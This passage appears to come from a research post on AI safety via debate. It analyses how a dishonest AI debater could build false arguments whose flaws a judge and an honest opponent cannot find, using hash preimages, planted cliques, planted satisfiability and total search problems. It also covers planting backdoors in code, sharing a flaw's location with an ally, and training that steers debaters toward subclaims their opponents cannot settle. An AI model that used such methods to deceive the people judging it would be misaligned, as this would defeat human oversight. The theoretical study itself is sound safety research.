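The reply to her comment was that weak forms of obfuscation are probably common. Suppose the task is to find the best delivery route. Alice offers the best one she has found, knowing that more work would turn up a better one, and Bob can't immediately name it. But with more computing time, Bob can usually find an improvement, so the judge can test the answer by seeing whether it changes when one side gets more resources.

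Extra resources don't help with factoring in this way. The reply describes "an extremely wide gap between nothing and finding a prime factor". Lu's computation took 4,900 GPU-days, of which 3,813 went on collecting billions of numerical relations and 467 on combining them. If Lu had stopped after collecting the relations, he would have had no factor and no idea which interval to look in. An honest debater with a slightly larger compute budget still has nothing to show the judge unless it covers the whole computation.

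On this view, theorists need to show that such wide gaps occur only with extra structure that debate rules can exploit. Neither side of the exchange claimed to have shown this. The factoring example can't settle it either, since factoring became the basis of RSA encryption because people had failed to find an efficient way to factor large numbers.

### Who paid for the hardness

RSA-2048 belongs to a series of challenge numbers. According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), the challenges date from 1991 and were meant to encourage research into factoring. Making such a number takes little computation. About one odd number in 355 is prime at the required size, so finding two primes takes around 700 primality tests, which run in a few seconds to minutes. The primes then need to be multiplied once.

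The dishonest debater does none of this work, because it is given the number, but it benefits from the maker's choice of primes. About 92% of 617-digit numbers have a prime factor below 1,000, and an opponent given one of those would find a false interval by trying at most 168 primes. A false interval is hard to find for RSA-2048 because the maker chose a number with no small factors.

A dishonest debater could also generate its own hard-to-factor number in the same few seconds. It would then know the factors, and therefore which of its claims was false, so the argument would no longer be obfuscated in the strict sense. An opponent able to read the debater's internal activations, as Irving and colleagues proposed, might find the false claim that way. This would not work with RSA-2048, because the debater doesn't know the factors and so can't know which claim is false.

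In either case the number has to be relevant to the question being debated. The dishonest debater doesn't choose that question, and few questions are about whether a 617-digit number is prime. Such numbers come up naturally in a debate about the security of encryption software, but in a debate about a melting iceberg the debater would have to explain to the judge why the number was relevant.

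## One-way functions and planted flaws

Multiplying two large primes, as the makers of RSA-2048 did, is a candidate one-way function, meaning a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. A dishonest debater can turn any one-way function into a false claim that takes almost no computation to make. How widely such claims can be made therefore depends partly on whether one-way functions exist.

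### A false claim from a hash function

Let $f$ be a function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. To test whether it is one-way, someone picks a random string $x$ of $n$ bits and gives an algorithm $A$ the value $f(x)$. $A$ has to return a preimage of that value, meaning any string that $f$ maps to it. The function is one-way if, for every efficient $A$ (including those that toss coins) and every constant $c$,

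$$\Pr_{x}\big[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)\big] < \frac{1}{n^c}$$

once $n$ is large enough. The probability is over random $x$, so a one-way function may still be easy to invert on a few unusual outputs. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, list candidates based on factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems. Nobody has proved that any function is one-way.

To build the lie, the debater picks a random $x$, computes $y = f(x)$, and claims that $y$ has no $n$-bit preimage. At each challenge, it defends the claim by fixing one more bit, which splits the remaining strings in half. Barnes and colleagues' debate about whether any string meets a condition works the same way, but here the debater makes up the condition, which is that $f$ maps the string to $y$.

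A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into 256 random-looking bits, can serve as $f$. For the short inputs below, no known method of finding $x$ is much faster than trying one string after another. The debater evaluates $f$ once to build the claim and a judge who is shown $x$ also evaluates it once, whatever the length of $x$, but the opponent's search grows quickly as $x$ gets longer.

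| Length of $x$ | Average evaluations to find $x$ | Time at a trillion evaluations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 520,000 | Half a microsecond |
| 40 bits | 550 billion | Half a second |
| 64 bits | $9.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 107 days |
| 128 bits | $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ | 5.4 billion billion years |

At 128 bits the debate lasts 128 rounds, in which the dishonest debater writes 256 short claims.

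With this lie, unlike with an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater knows where the flaw is, and the honest debater may not even know that there is one. This is because $y$ looks like any other 256-bit value, and only one in $2^{128}$ of those has a 128-bit preimage.

Both differences disappear if $f$ is a one-way permutation, a one-way function for which every $n$-bit string is the output of exactly one $n$-bit input. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam, in *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?*, point out that a challenger with a one-way permutation can pick $y$ at random, whereas one with an ordinary one-way function has to pick $x$ first. A debater that picks $y$ at random doesn't know its preimage, but both sides know that one exists, so the argument is obfuscated in the strict sense. It also has the weakness of the factoring example, because the honest debater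 can prove in a sentence that every $y$ has a preimage.

### Hiding a flaw in random data

A judge may distrust a claim about hash values because it looks like a puzzle. Theorists have also studied flaws planted in data that looks more ordinary.

Suppose there are a million people, and a coin toss for each pair decides whether the two know each other. A clique is a group in which everyone knows everyone else. The largest clique among $n$ people will almost certainly have about $2\log_2 n$ members, or about 40 for a million people. The dishonest debater secretly picks 200 people, introduces them to one another, and claims that no clique of 200 exists. About half of the 19,900 pairs among those 200 people already knew each other, so the debater changes only around 10,000 pairs out of 500 billion. An opponent who can name the 200 people wins at once, since the judge only has to look up 19,900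 pairs.

The obvious way to find the group is to look for people with unusually many acquaintances. A typical person has 500,000, give or take 500. Being in the planted clique adds about 100, which is too few to notice within that variation. If the debater had planted a clique of 10,000, each member would have gained about 5,000 acquaintances and stood out. This method therefore needs a clique somewhat larger than $\sqrt{n}$, which is 1,000 here.

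Better algorithms combine information from many people at once. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques*, collect the best known running times and improve several. A method from 2015 finds a clique of $0.61\sqrt{n}$ members in about $n^2$ steps. Their method finds a clique of $0.33\sqrt{n}$ members in about $n^{2.37}$ steps and a clique of $0.076\sqrt{n}$ members in about $n^{4.2}$ steps. Among a million people, ignoring constant factors, finding a clique of 607 members takes $10^{12}$ steps, 332 members takes $1.7 \times 10^{14}$, and 76 members takes $1.6 \times 10^{25}$. For small cliques, halving the size multiplies the running time by about $n$.

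If the clique grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, say as $n^{0.4}$, nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding it. Exhaustive search still works for any clique noticeably larger than $2\log_2 n$, but for a million people it would have to check about $10^{192}$ groups of 40. The evidence that no efficient method exists between these two sizes is indirect. Kunisky and Mao cite proofs that several broad families of algorithms fail in this range, though one of these proofs doesn't quite cover all of it.

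Planted satisfiability allows a similar lie about a list of conditions. In 3-SAT, each condition, or clause, contains three true-or-false variables, any of which may be negated, and holds if at least one of the three terms is true. The dishonest debater secretly chooses a value for every variable, writes only clauses that hold under those values, and claims that no values satisfy the whole list. Stating the hidden values refutes the claim.

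The simplest way to do this hides the values badly. Three terms can be true or false in eight combinations, and the debater excludes only the one in which all three are false. Each term is true in four of the remaining seven, so a variable whose hidden value is "true" appears without negation in 57% of its clauses, and a majority vote over those clauses recovers the value. *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) notes that this takes linear time.

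A careful debater uses only the four combinations with an odd number of true terms. Each term is then true half the time, and the four possible combinations of any two terms are equally common, so counting single terms or pairs doesn't reveal the hidden values. But "an odd number of these three is true" is a linear equation, and Gaussian elimination quickly solves a system of such equations. To block this, the debater can mix in some random clauses. If these make up 4% of the list, the hidden values will break about one clause in 200, and the debater has to adjust the claim slightly, for instance to say that no choice of values satisfies 99% of the clauses.

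The length of the list also matters. Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2013), in *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions*, explain that the hidden solution becomes the only one at around $n \log n$ clauses, where $n$ is the number of variables. For the best-hidden solutions, the known efficient algorithms need around $n^{k/2}$ clauses, where $k$ is the number of terms per clause. With 10,000 variables and three terms, the solution becomes unique at very roughly 90,000 clauses, but the algorithms need about a million. With five terms, they need about 10 billion. The paper also proves a matching lower bound for statistical algorithms, which learn about the clauses only by estimating averages over them. Elimination is not a statistical algorithm, so the bound doesn't rule out another algebraic method that needs fewer clauses.

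In this setting, a longer argument helps the opponent because every clause reveals a little about the hidden values. Extending the trees of claims built from undecided propositions makes the opponent's task harder, because each new level doubles the number of places to search.

Planting more flaws doesn't necessarily make one easier to find. Ahmadi and colleagues constructed formulas with several hidden solutions and proved that statistical algorithms still have trouble telling them from random ones. *Multiple Planted Structures Below $\sqrt{n}$* (2026) examines whether many small cliques are easier to detect than one and proves limits for two families of methods.

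### When planted flaws can exist

In the hash, clique and satisfiability examples, the dishonest debater produces an argument together with its flaw. Suppose it has an efficient program $S$, called a sampler, that takes a string of random bits $r$ and outputs an argument $a$ and a flaw $w$. The judge can quickly check that $w$ is a flaw in $a$, but an efficient opponent who sees only $a$ has a negligible chance of finding one. Such a sampler exists if and only if one-way functions exist. Liu and Pass, and also Pass and Venkitasubramaniam, credit this equivalence to Russell Impagliazzo. Cryptographers usually state it for "hard solved instances", which are hard problems generated along with their solutions.

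The hash example proves one direction. Given a one-way function $f$, the sampler uses its random bits as $x$, outputs the claim that $f(x)$ has no preimage, and gives $x$ as the flaw.

For the other direction, suppose we have a sampler, and let $g(r)$ be the argument it outputs on random bits $r$, without the flaw. An opponent who could efficiently invert $g$ could take the debater's argument $a$ and compute random bits $r'$ with $g(r') = a$. Running the sampler on $r'$ would then produce $a$ again, along with a flaw in it. The bits $r'$ may differ from the ones the debater used, but any flaw refutes the argument. Since no efficient opponent can find a flaw, $g$ must be one-way.

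This proof assumes that the sampler never makes a mistake. Suppose that 100 different random strings lead to the same argument, and that the sampler gives the wrong location for the flaw on one of them. An inverter might return that string every time, so the opponent needs a string chosen almost uniformly from all 100. Impagliazzo and Luby showed in 1989 that this is possible for most outputs of any efficiently computable function if there are no one-way functions. As *Average-Case Complexity* explains, an algorithm can then return nearly uniform preimages of those outputs in time polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the permitted deviation from uniform.

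*Statistical Zero Knowledge and quantum one-way functions* describes their method, which uses random hashing. Say that 1,000 strings lead to argument $a$. The opponent picks a random hash function with 16,000 possible values and then picks one of the values. It asks the inverter for a string that leads to $a$ and also has that hash value. Usually there is none, but after about 16 attempts a string turns up. Nearly all of the 1,000 strings have a hash value to themselves, so each is about equally likely to be the one returned. (In practice the opponent would also have to estimate how many strings there are.)

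The equivalence means that if one-way functions exist, then on at least some subjects a debater can build, in polynomial time, a false argument whose flaw no polynomial-time opponent will find. If they do not exist, an opponent can trace every efficiently planted flaw by reconstructing how the debater made the argument. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kalai write in *Open questions* (2024) that most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, although proving it would require proving something stronger than P ≠ NP. They add that almost any complicated function someone makes up has a good chance of being hard to invert.

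However, a dishonest debater needs less than the equivalence provides. Cryptographers want problems with known solutions because legitimate users have to prove that they know something an eavesdropper doesn't. Impagliazzo (1995) remarks in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* that a problem nobody can answer is useless for this purpose. A dishonest debater could still use such a problem, because it never has to reveal the flaw in its argument. So even without one-way functions, it might be able to generate arguments whose flaws nobody can find, including the debater itself.

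That debater would still want to be sure that its argument was false, since otherwise it might defend the truth by accident. This wouldn't matter to a debater that only wants to win. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam describe two natural ways to generate problems that certainly have a solution. One is to generate the solution along with the problem, which corresponds to planting a flaw. The other is to use a kind of problem that always has a solution, as with the one-way permutation. They proved that if some problem in NP is hard on typical inputs (in a slightly strengthened sense), then at least one of these ways produces hard problems.

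One-way functions also supply the undecided propositions that the recipe for false arguments needs. *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* defines a one-way predicate as a yes-or-no question for which someone can generate random examples with a chosen answer, while nobody else can guess that answer noticeably better than chance. One-way predicates exist exactly when one-way functions do. With a one-way predicate, a debater could generate all 20 propositions for a 20-level tree in well under a second, without testing any of them. But these propositions would have nothing to do with an iceberg, so the hard part of the recipe would remain.

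### Gaps that are only polynomial

With one-way functions, the computation needed for the search grows faster than any polynomial. In some constructions it grows much more slowly, and Merkle's puzzles are the standard example. In 1974 Ralph Merkle devised a way for two strangers to agree on a secret while an eavesdropper reads all their messages. In the original scheme, as *Breaking One-Round Key-Agreement Protocols in the Random Oracle Model* (2008) describes it, Alice sends Bob many puzzles, each of which he could solve, and he solves one chosen at random.

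Corrigan-Gibbs and Kalai give a version with a hash function. Suppose Alice picks a million random numbers between one and a trillion and publishes their hashes, and Bob does the same. They have about a 63% chance of picking a number in common, which they recognise by its matching hashes. If no hashes match, they start again. The eavesdropper sees which hashes match but not the number behind them, and has to hash about half a trillion numbers on average to find it. In general, Alice and Bob each compute $n$ hashes and the eavesdropper has to compute on the order of $n^2$. *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal* (Barak and Mahmoody, 2008) proved that no scheme that treats the hash function as a black box returning random values can do better than this quadratic gap.

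A quadratic gap is a serious problem for two debaters with equal budgets, even though complexity theory counts $n^2$ as feasible. Suppose each can use $10^{12}$ steps, and an argument that takes $b$ steps to build takes $b^2$ steps to search. The honest debater can then fully search any argument that took up to a million steps to build. If its opponent uses ten million steps, a hundred-thousandth of its budget, the honest debater can cover only 1% of the search.

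Giving both sides more computation makes this worse. With budgets of $10^{18}$ steps, the dishonest debater gets beyond its opponent's reach by spending just over a billionth of its budget. To keep up, the honest debater would need the square of what its opponent spends. A constant gap is much easier to deal with. If searching always took ten times as much computation as building, the rules could simply give the honest side ten times the budget. (The judge doesn't know which side is honest, so in practice both would have to be able to claim the extra computation when they were attacking.)

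With the best known algorithms, the planted clique of 76 members also has a roughly quadratic gap. Tossing a coin for every pair takes about $n^2$ steps, and finding the clique takes about $n^{4.2}$.

Creating a small gap of this kind can also require a lot of text. Merkle's scheme needs messages about as long as the computation used to produce them. *On the Communication Complexity of Key-Agreement Protocols* (2021) gives this as one reason to doubt that the scheme is practical. A debater limited to short statements could not publish a million hashes, but one that submits a large program or dataset could.

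### Catching a planter

A debater that plants a flaw knows where it is, so an opponent might find it by reading the debater's activations, just as it might find the factors of a number the debater made by multiplying primes. An opponent might also get $x$ by questioning a copy of the debater. The copy would need the original's memory, or at least the random bits from which the original generated $x$, because a fresh copy knows no more about $x$ than the opponent does. Neither method works against a debater that drew $y$ at random for a one-way permutation, because that debater doesn't know $x$ either.

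A fresh copy can still be useful if the honest debater plants the flaw. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes this for the factoring debate, where one debater claims to know that none of its intervals contains a factor. The honest debater multiplies two new primes and asks a copy of its opponent that hasn't seen the debate the same kind of question about the product. If the copy doesn't answer correctly, the honest debater can move the debate to the new number, whose factors it knows. Otherwise, it has to attack one of the original intervals.

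For this to work, the honest debater must be able to generate questions with known answers, and the copy must be unable to tell them from the real ones. The post gives an example where the first condition fails. The task is to find a string $w$ that, hashed together with a given string $x$, produces one fixed value. Nobody can plant a solution, because choosing $w$ first leaves no control over the hash. If the question may name any target value, planting is easy, because the planter can choose $x$ and $w$, compute the hash and make it the target. Planting is also possible in planted clique and satisfiability, where the planter can adjust the acquaintances or the negations to fit the solution.

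A reader objected that the copy could answer "I don't know". The reply was that such an answer would count against the dishonest debater only if the planted questions were known to be about as hard as the real ones, and that nobody knew how to state this assumption usefully.

Planting also requires control over the problem, which a debater often lacks. Suppose a hospital asks whether any rota can satisfy all its staffing rules, which is a satisfiability question. A dishonest debater could claim that no such rota exists, but the hospital wrote the rules, so the debater cannot plant a solution in them. The evidence that planted solutions are hard to find concerns clauses drawn from particular random distributions, whereas staffing rules have many regularities that a good scheduling program can use. The debater has more control when it produces the object under discussion, such as a computer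 program or a trained model, in which it could plant a backdoor.

The debater has some freedom in other debates too, because it chooses its own subclaims. But a hash value, like a 617-digit number, is hard to make relevant to a melting iceberg. The debater would need a one-way function whose inputs and outputs were ordinary statements about ice and water. The equivalence neither rules out such a function nor gives a way to construct one. Barnes and Christiano's physics arguments did not rely on planted flaws, since the people who wrote them could not find the flaws either.

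## Hard in the worst case, hard on average

Finding a flaw that a judge can check is usually an NP search problem, whether the flaw is a prime factor, a hospital rota that meets all the rules or a false leaf in a tree of claims. Many such problems are NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for solving any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. But NP-hardness describes only the worst case, so it doesn't guarantee that a dishonest debater can always hide a false step easily. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, but these may be rare, and there may be no efficient way to find them. A dishonest debater has to produce one during a debate, about a question that someone has asked.

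### Problems with a distribution attached

Theorists use distributional problems to describe how hard a problem typically is. A distributional problem is a pair $(L, D)$, where $L$ is a yes-or-no problem and $D$ is an efficient program that draws random inputs of each size $n$. For example, 3-SAT becomes a distributional problem when each input is drawn with $n$ variables and $4n$ random clauses. The same $L$ may be much easier or much harder with a different $D$.

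*Average-case Complexity Through the Lens of Interactive Puzzles* (Pass and Venkitasubramaniam, 2020) calls such a problem hard on average if, for some $\delta > 0$, no efficient algorithm answers correctly with probability above $1 - \delta$ at every large size.

Defining "easy on average" takes more care, because moving an algorithm to a different machine can greatly increase its average running time. Suppose an algorithm takes $n^2$ steps on most inputs of length $n$ and $2^n$ steps on one input in $2^n$. For $n = 30$, the average is about 901 steps. On a machine that needs the square of the original number of steps, the average rises to over a billion, almost entirely because of one input in a billion. Leonid Levin's definition avoids this problem. In Impagliazzo's restatement, the algorithm receives an input and a tolerance $\delta$. It must run in time polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$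 and never give a wrong answer, but it may answer "don't know" on at most a fraction $\delta$ of inputs.

This definition sets a lower bound on the computation needed to find a hard input. Drawing random inputs until one takes the algorithm more than $T$ steps must itself take at least about $T^{\varepsilon}$ steps, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The person posing problems therefore has at most a polynomial advantage over the person solving them. That advantage can still be large in a debate, since $\varepsilon = 1/2$ allows the same quadratic gap as Merkle's puzzles.

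### Five possible worlds

Nobody knows how hard NP problems are on average. In 1995 Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, any of which might be ours. He illustrated them with Professor Grouse, the teacher of the young Gauss, who wants to humiliate his pupil with a problem Gauss cannot solve. A dishonest debater is in a similar position, except that Grouse must later show the class the answer.

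| World | What holds there | What a dishonest debater can build |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Nothing with a checkable flaw that an efficient opponent cannot find |
| Heuristica | Hard inputs exist, but no efficient program draws them often | Arguments that are hard to refute, at a build cost that rises with the search cost |
| Pessiland | Some efficient program draws hard inputs, but there are no one-way functions | Cheap arguments whose flaws nobody can find, including the debater |
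| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not | Cheap arguments with planted flaws as well |
| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret while others listen | Planted flaws whose location the debater can share with an ally in front of its opponent |

Heuristica matches the view that building a lie takes about as much effort as solving the problem it hides. In Heuristica, Impagliazzo writes, Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss cannot solve in a day, and a year to find one that Gauss cannot solve in a month.

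However, the time needed to solve a problem may depend on how long it took to devise. Suppose that solving a problem always takes twice as long as devising it, and that each solution leads to the next problem. If the first problem takes time $T$ to devise, it takes $2T$ to solve. Counting that work, the second takes $3T$ to devise and $6T$ to solve, and the third takes $9T$ and $18T$. The twenty-first takes about 3.5 billion $T$ to devise. A dishonest debater gains nothing from this if it has to do all the earlier work itself, because the time it spends also triples at every step.

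A debater does gain if someone else has already found a hard problem. Impagliazzo's example is chip design, where engineers want the smallest circuit that computes a given function. In Heuristica, a program could find the errors in most faulty circuits. But the smallest circuits result from a very long search, and he sees no reason why they should not be among the rare ones on which the program fails. A debater defending a faulty circuit of that kind would have a hard problem without having to search for it, as it does with RSA-2048.

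In Pessiland, Grouse can set problems that Gauss can't solve, but he can't solve them either. This world still suits a dishonest debater, which never has to reveal the flaw in its argument. There are no one-way functions there, and Impagliazzo notes that without them, an observer could learn how an unknown program behaves on typical inputs by watching its inputs and outputs. An honest debater could therefore learn to predict its opponent's moves, but that wouldn't help it find the flaw, because the opponent doesn't know where the flaw is.

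In Cryptomania, Grouse and his favourite pupil can talk in front of the class and agree on a problem that they both know the answer to but that Gauss, who hears every word, cannot solve. Similarly, a debater that hid a bug in a program could tell an ally where it is without the opponent finding out, even if the opponent reads every message. Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was the closest to our world because RSA seemed secure, but he called the evidence for public-key cryptography fragile.

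In the hopeful worlds (Algorithmica and Heuristica), checkable flaws are typically easy to find on every subject, whichever efficient program generates the inputs. The bleak worlds (Pessiland, Minicrypt and Cryptomania) require only one subject with hard inputs, and that subject may be unrelated to the debate.

### Flaws that certainly exist

When an argument is obfuscated in the strict sense, both debaters know that it contains a flaw. This corresponds to a total search problem in complexity theory, in which every input has a solution. The class TFNP contains the total search problems whose solutions are short and easy to check. Formally, such a problem is a relation $S(x, y)$, computable in polynomial time, with a polynomial $q$ such that every $x$ has some $y$ of length at most $q(|x|)$ for which $S(x, y)$ holds.

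For example, a dishonest debater could claim that no two 257-bit strings have the same SHA-256 value. There are twice as many such strings as possible values, so the claim must be false. To refute it with an example, the honest debater needs to find two of these strings with the same value. The general method, hashing random strings until two values match, takes around $2^{128}$ evaluations.

Other total problems rest on less obvious principles. In a huge directed graph where each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, a path that starts at a node with no arrow in must end somewhere, but following it may take exponentially long. Problems of this kind form the class PPAD, which includes finding a Nash equilibrium of a game. *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPAD is hard on average if everyone can query the same random function. A solver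 that makes polynomially many queries then has a negligible chance of finding a solution. Nobody has derived the hardness of PPAD, or of any other standard subclass of TFNP, from one-way functions alone.

Lies based on these subclasses have the same weakness as the factoring example. Theorists define each subclass by the principle that guarantees its problems have solutions, so the honest debater can cite that principle to prove that a flaw exists.

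NP-hardness is not useful for showing that total problems are hard. Suppose someone could efficiently translate every 3-SAT formula into a total problem, so that any solution reveals whether the formula is satisfiable. The solution would then be a short certificate for an unsatisfiable formula. Every problem in NP would have short certificates for "no" as well as for "yes". Theorists write this as NP = coNP, and most believe it is false. So a proof that finding flaws is NP-hard almost certainly has to include arguments that may not contain a flaw. Such a proof is little help in judging how hard it is to find flaws in debates where both sides know there is one.

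Average-case hardness is more useful than worst-case hardness. In *The Journey from NP to TFNP Hardness*, Hubáček, Naor and Yogev (2016) assume that some NP problem has an efficient sampler whose instances no efficient algorithm can decide noticeably better than by guessing. They prove that some total search problem is then also hard on average, if the program checking its solutions may use a polynomial amount of fixed advice for each input size. The advice is unnecessary if they also assume that some function computable in time $2^{O(n)}$ requires circuits of size $2^{\Omega(n)}$, even when the circuits have special gates that decide statements of the form "for every $u$ there is a $v$".

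Their method uses a fixed list of random strings, called shifts. Suppose that 100 random bits determine an input to the hard problem, that half of all inputs have a solution, and that the list has 200 shifts of 100 bits each. Given any 100-bit string $r$, flipping its bits wherever the first shift has a 1 produces a string that determines an input. Doing the same with the other shifts gives 200 inputs, and the new problem is to solve any one of them. For a particular $r$, the chance that all 200 lack a solution is $2^{-200}$. There are $2^{100}$ possible strings $r$, so the chance that the shifts fail for at least one of them is at most $2^{-100}$. Nearly every list of shifts therefore makes the problem total, and the advice is one list that works.

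The new problem stays hard because an algorithm that could solve one of the 200 inputs could also solve the original problem, with a success rate at most about 200 times lower. This requires inputs that remain hard for someone who sees the random bits used to generate them. Planted cliques don't qualify, since those bits reveal the clique's members. Hubáček and colleagues prove that every hard-on-average problem in NP leads to one that meets this requirement.

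A dishonest debater could use a simpler version, drawing 200 inputs independently and claiming that none of them has a solution. The claim is false except with probability $2^{-200}$, which is close enough to certainty for a debate, so the debater needs neither shifts nor advice. Both sides know that at least one of the 200 inputs has a solution, but neither can find one to show where the argument fails. Such an argument takes little computation to build in any world where NP is hard on average in this sense, including Pessiland.

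Pass and Venkitasubramaniam prove, without the advice or the circuit assumption, that average-case hardness in NP gives either one-way functions or a hard total problem. Their proof requires every efficient algorithm to fail on the NP problem at all large input sizes, while the total problem may be hard only at infinitely many of them. Such a total problem must exist in Pessiland, because Pessiland has no one-way functions.

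Pass and Venkitasubramaniam's proof lets the solver choose the shifts. In a game with three moves, the solver announces shifts, a challenger sends a random string, and the solver must solve one of the inputs produced by shifting that string. Good shifts always exist, so a solver with unlimited computing power always wins. The proof then changes the order. The challenger first sends many random strings, and the solver replies with a single list of shifts and a solution for each string. This version has two moves and an answer always exists, so it is a total search problem. The solver could now tailor its shifts to the strings, but if there are no one-way functions, an efficient player could invert any successful tailoring strategy and use it to win the original game, which is assumed to be hard.

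The number of flaws can also be very small. Under stronger cryptographic assumptions, Hubáček and colleagues construct a total problem with at most two solutions. In debate terms, someone presents two outputs of a one-way function and a proof that at least one has a preimage, but the proof doesn't help anyone find it. A dishonest debater can claim that neither output has a preimage, and both sides can verify that this is false. Whoever wrote the proof had to know a preimage, so the debater can be ignorant of it only if someone else supplied the pair.

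### From the worst case to the average

For some problems, the worst case and the typical case are equally hard. One example is the discrete logarithm, where the problem is to find $x$ such that $g^x$ leaves remainder $y$ when divided by $p$, given a prime $p$, a generator $g$ and a value $y$. Anyone can disguise $y$ as a random input by choosing a random $r$ and multiplying $y$ by $g^r$. The answer to the disguised input is $x + r$ (modulo $p - 1$), so subtracting $r$ gives $x$. An algorithm that solves only 1% of random inputs can therefore solve any input after about 100 attempts, so there are no rare hard cases to look for when $p$ and $g$ are fixed.

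In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved a similar result for lattices by reducing the worst case of one problem to typical cases of another. A lattice is the regular grid of points formed by adding and subtracting a set of basis vectors. Finding its shortest nonzero vector seems hard in hundreds of dimensions. Ajtai's random problem starts with a table of random numbers with $n$ rows and $m$ columns. The task is to find small whole-number coefficients, not all zero, that make the weighted sum of the columns zero modulo $q$.

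With enough columns, this is also a total problem. For $n = 256$, $q = 4{,}096$ and $m = 3{,}073$, there are $2^{3073}$ sets of columns but only $2^{3072}$ possible sums, so two different sets must have the same sum. Subtracting one set from the other gives coefficients of −1, 0 and 1.

Suppose an algorithm could solve this for random tables. Someone could then use it on an arbitrary lattice by choosing random points, spread widely enough that their positions relative to the lattice are almost uniform, and turning these positions into the columns of a table. The algorithm returns small coefficients, which combine the points into a lattice vector shorter than the ones the procedure started with. Repeating this estimates the length of the shortest vector to within a polynomial factor, for every lattice.

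A dishonest debater can use this to construct a lie easily, with unusually good reason to think a counterexample will be hard to find. It fills in a random table and claims that no two sets of columns have the same sum. An opponent that could typically find two sets with the same sum could also approximate shortest vectors in the worst lattices. But the honest debater can prove the claim false by counting, without finding the sets.

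The lattice result doesn't start from an NP-complete problem (one of the hardest problems in NP). For approximation factors above roughly $\sqrt{n}$, lattice problems have short certificates for both answers, so they cannot be NP-hard unless NP = coNP. In 2003 Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan found a reason to doubt that Ajtai's approach extends to NP-complete problems. They considered reductions that solve any input of an NP-complete problem by querying a solver that works on typical inputs of some problem in NP. If such a reduction exists and its queries are all fixed before any are answered, then "no" answers to NP problems have short certificates that a computer can check with a little fixed advice. The polynomial hierarchy, an infinite sequence of classes built on NP, would then collapse to its third level, which few researchers expect.

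The advice can record what fraction of typical inputs have the answer "yes". Someone who wants to prove a "no" runs the reduction and supplies certificates for all the questions whose answer is "yes". If they leave some out, the total falls short of the expected fraction and the checker detects the omission. The barrier doesn't apply to reductions whose later questions depend on earlier answers, or to arguments that use the solver's code. So P ≠ NP might still imply that some arguments are typically hard to refute, but nobody has proved that it does.

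The reassurance from Heuristica may not extend to debates with many rounds. Reductions from the worst case to the average case exist for PSPACE, the class that debate can decide with unlimited debaters, and Pass and Venkitasubramaniam use them to build games with many rounds. A challenger sends random strings, and a solver has to reply. An unlimited solver almost always wins, while an efficient one almost never does. With a constant number of rounds, such games exist only if NP is hard on average. If the number of rounds grows as $n^{\varepsilon}$, they exist exactly when efficient randomized algorithms cannot solve everything in PSPACE, which is the case even in Heuristica. However, the efficient solver doesn't know the right answer, so the games are closer to the debate about counting primes than to an obfuscated argument.

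### The questions that training draws

Training scores debaters on questions drawn from some distribution. Suppose one question in a million allows an argument that the honest debater cannot refute. A training run of 100,000 questions then has about a 90% chance of including no such question, so lying on them earns almost no reward. This is one reason to accept guarantees that hold only on average, such as those of prover-estimator debate. Rare cases could still matter after training if someone who wants a false answer can choose the questions.

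The question comes from the training distribution, but the debater chooses the subclaims and so influences what its opponent has to solve. An ordinary question about an iceberg may lead to unusual subclaims. If the debater is efficient, the question and the debater's strategy together form an efficient program for generating the opponent's problems. In Heuristica, flaws would typically be easy to find for every such program, so choosing the subclaims would gain the debater at most a polynomial advantage. In worlds where some problems are hard on average, the debater's advantage depends on whether a judge would accept any hard subclaims as relevant.

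Training could also make steering much easier than it looks in a single debate. Suppose that 1% of relevant subclaims are too hard for either side to decide. A debater that picks blindly needs about 2,000 levels to collect 20 of them. If it learns a habit that raises the share among its picks to 50%, such as preferring claims about turbulence to claims about energy, it needs only about 40. It doesn't have to test any subclaim or know why the habit works, because thousands of wins and losses in training have already shown which kinds of subclaims its opponents cannot settle.

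But the opponent trains on the same debates. The opponent may learn an efficient way to settle claims about turbulence, if one exists, and then the habit will stop working. If those claims are hard on average, no feasible amount of training will help the opponent settle them. The physics debates at OpenAI don't provide an estimate of how many relevant subclaims fall into each group.

Debate rules might also be able to exploit the distribution of questions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests this as a direction for research and considers one condition that would let honest debaters generate questions with known answers. Each question asks whether some $w$ passes a test $V$ on input $x$, and the condition is that every test appears as often as its opposite. A debater could then pick any $x$ and $w$, run the test, and ask about $V$ if $w$ passes or the opposite of $V$ if $w$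 fails, so that $w$ is a solution in both cases.

The condition is too strong. One natural test is whether a path between two points, visiting no point twice, has at most a given length. Such a path is easy to find. The opposite test requires a longer path, which is NP-hard to find. A distribution that met the condition would therefore include questions that no debater could be expected to answer.

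### Learning from verdicts alone

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that AI systems are unlikely to solve NP-hard problems in the worst case. When a system seems to solve one, as AlphaFold does with protein structures, they think it has probably learned something about the inputs that occur in nature. They therefore ask what debaters can learn from a judge's verdicts.

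In their model, a question arrives in each round. A Proposer answers yes or no and exchanges a fixed number of arguments with a Responder. The judge then gives a verdict using a rule the debaters don't know, though they know a class of rules that contains it. With perfect play, the rule always leads to the true answer. The debaters see the verdict but never the true answer, and the measure of success is how many wrong answers the Proposer gives.

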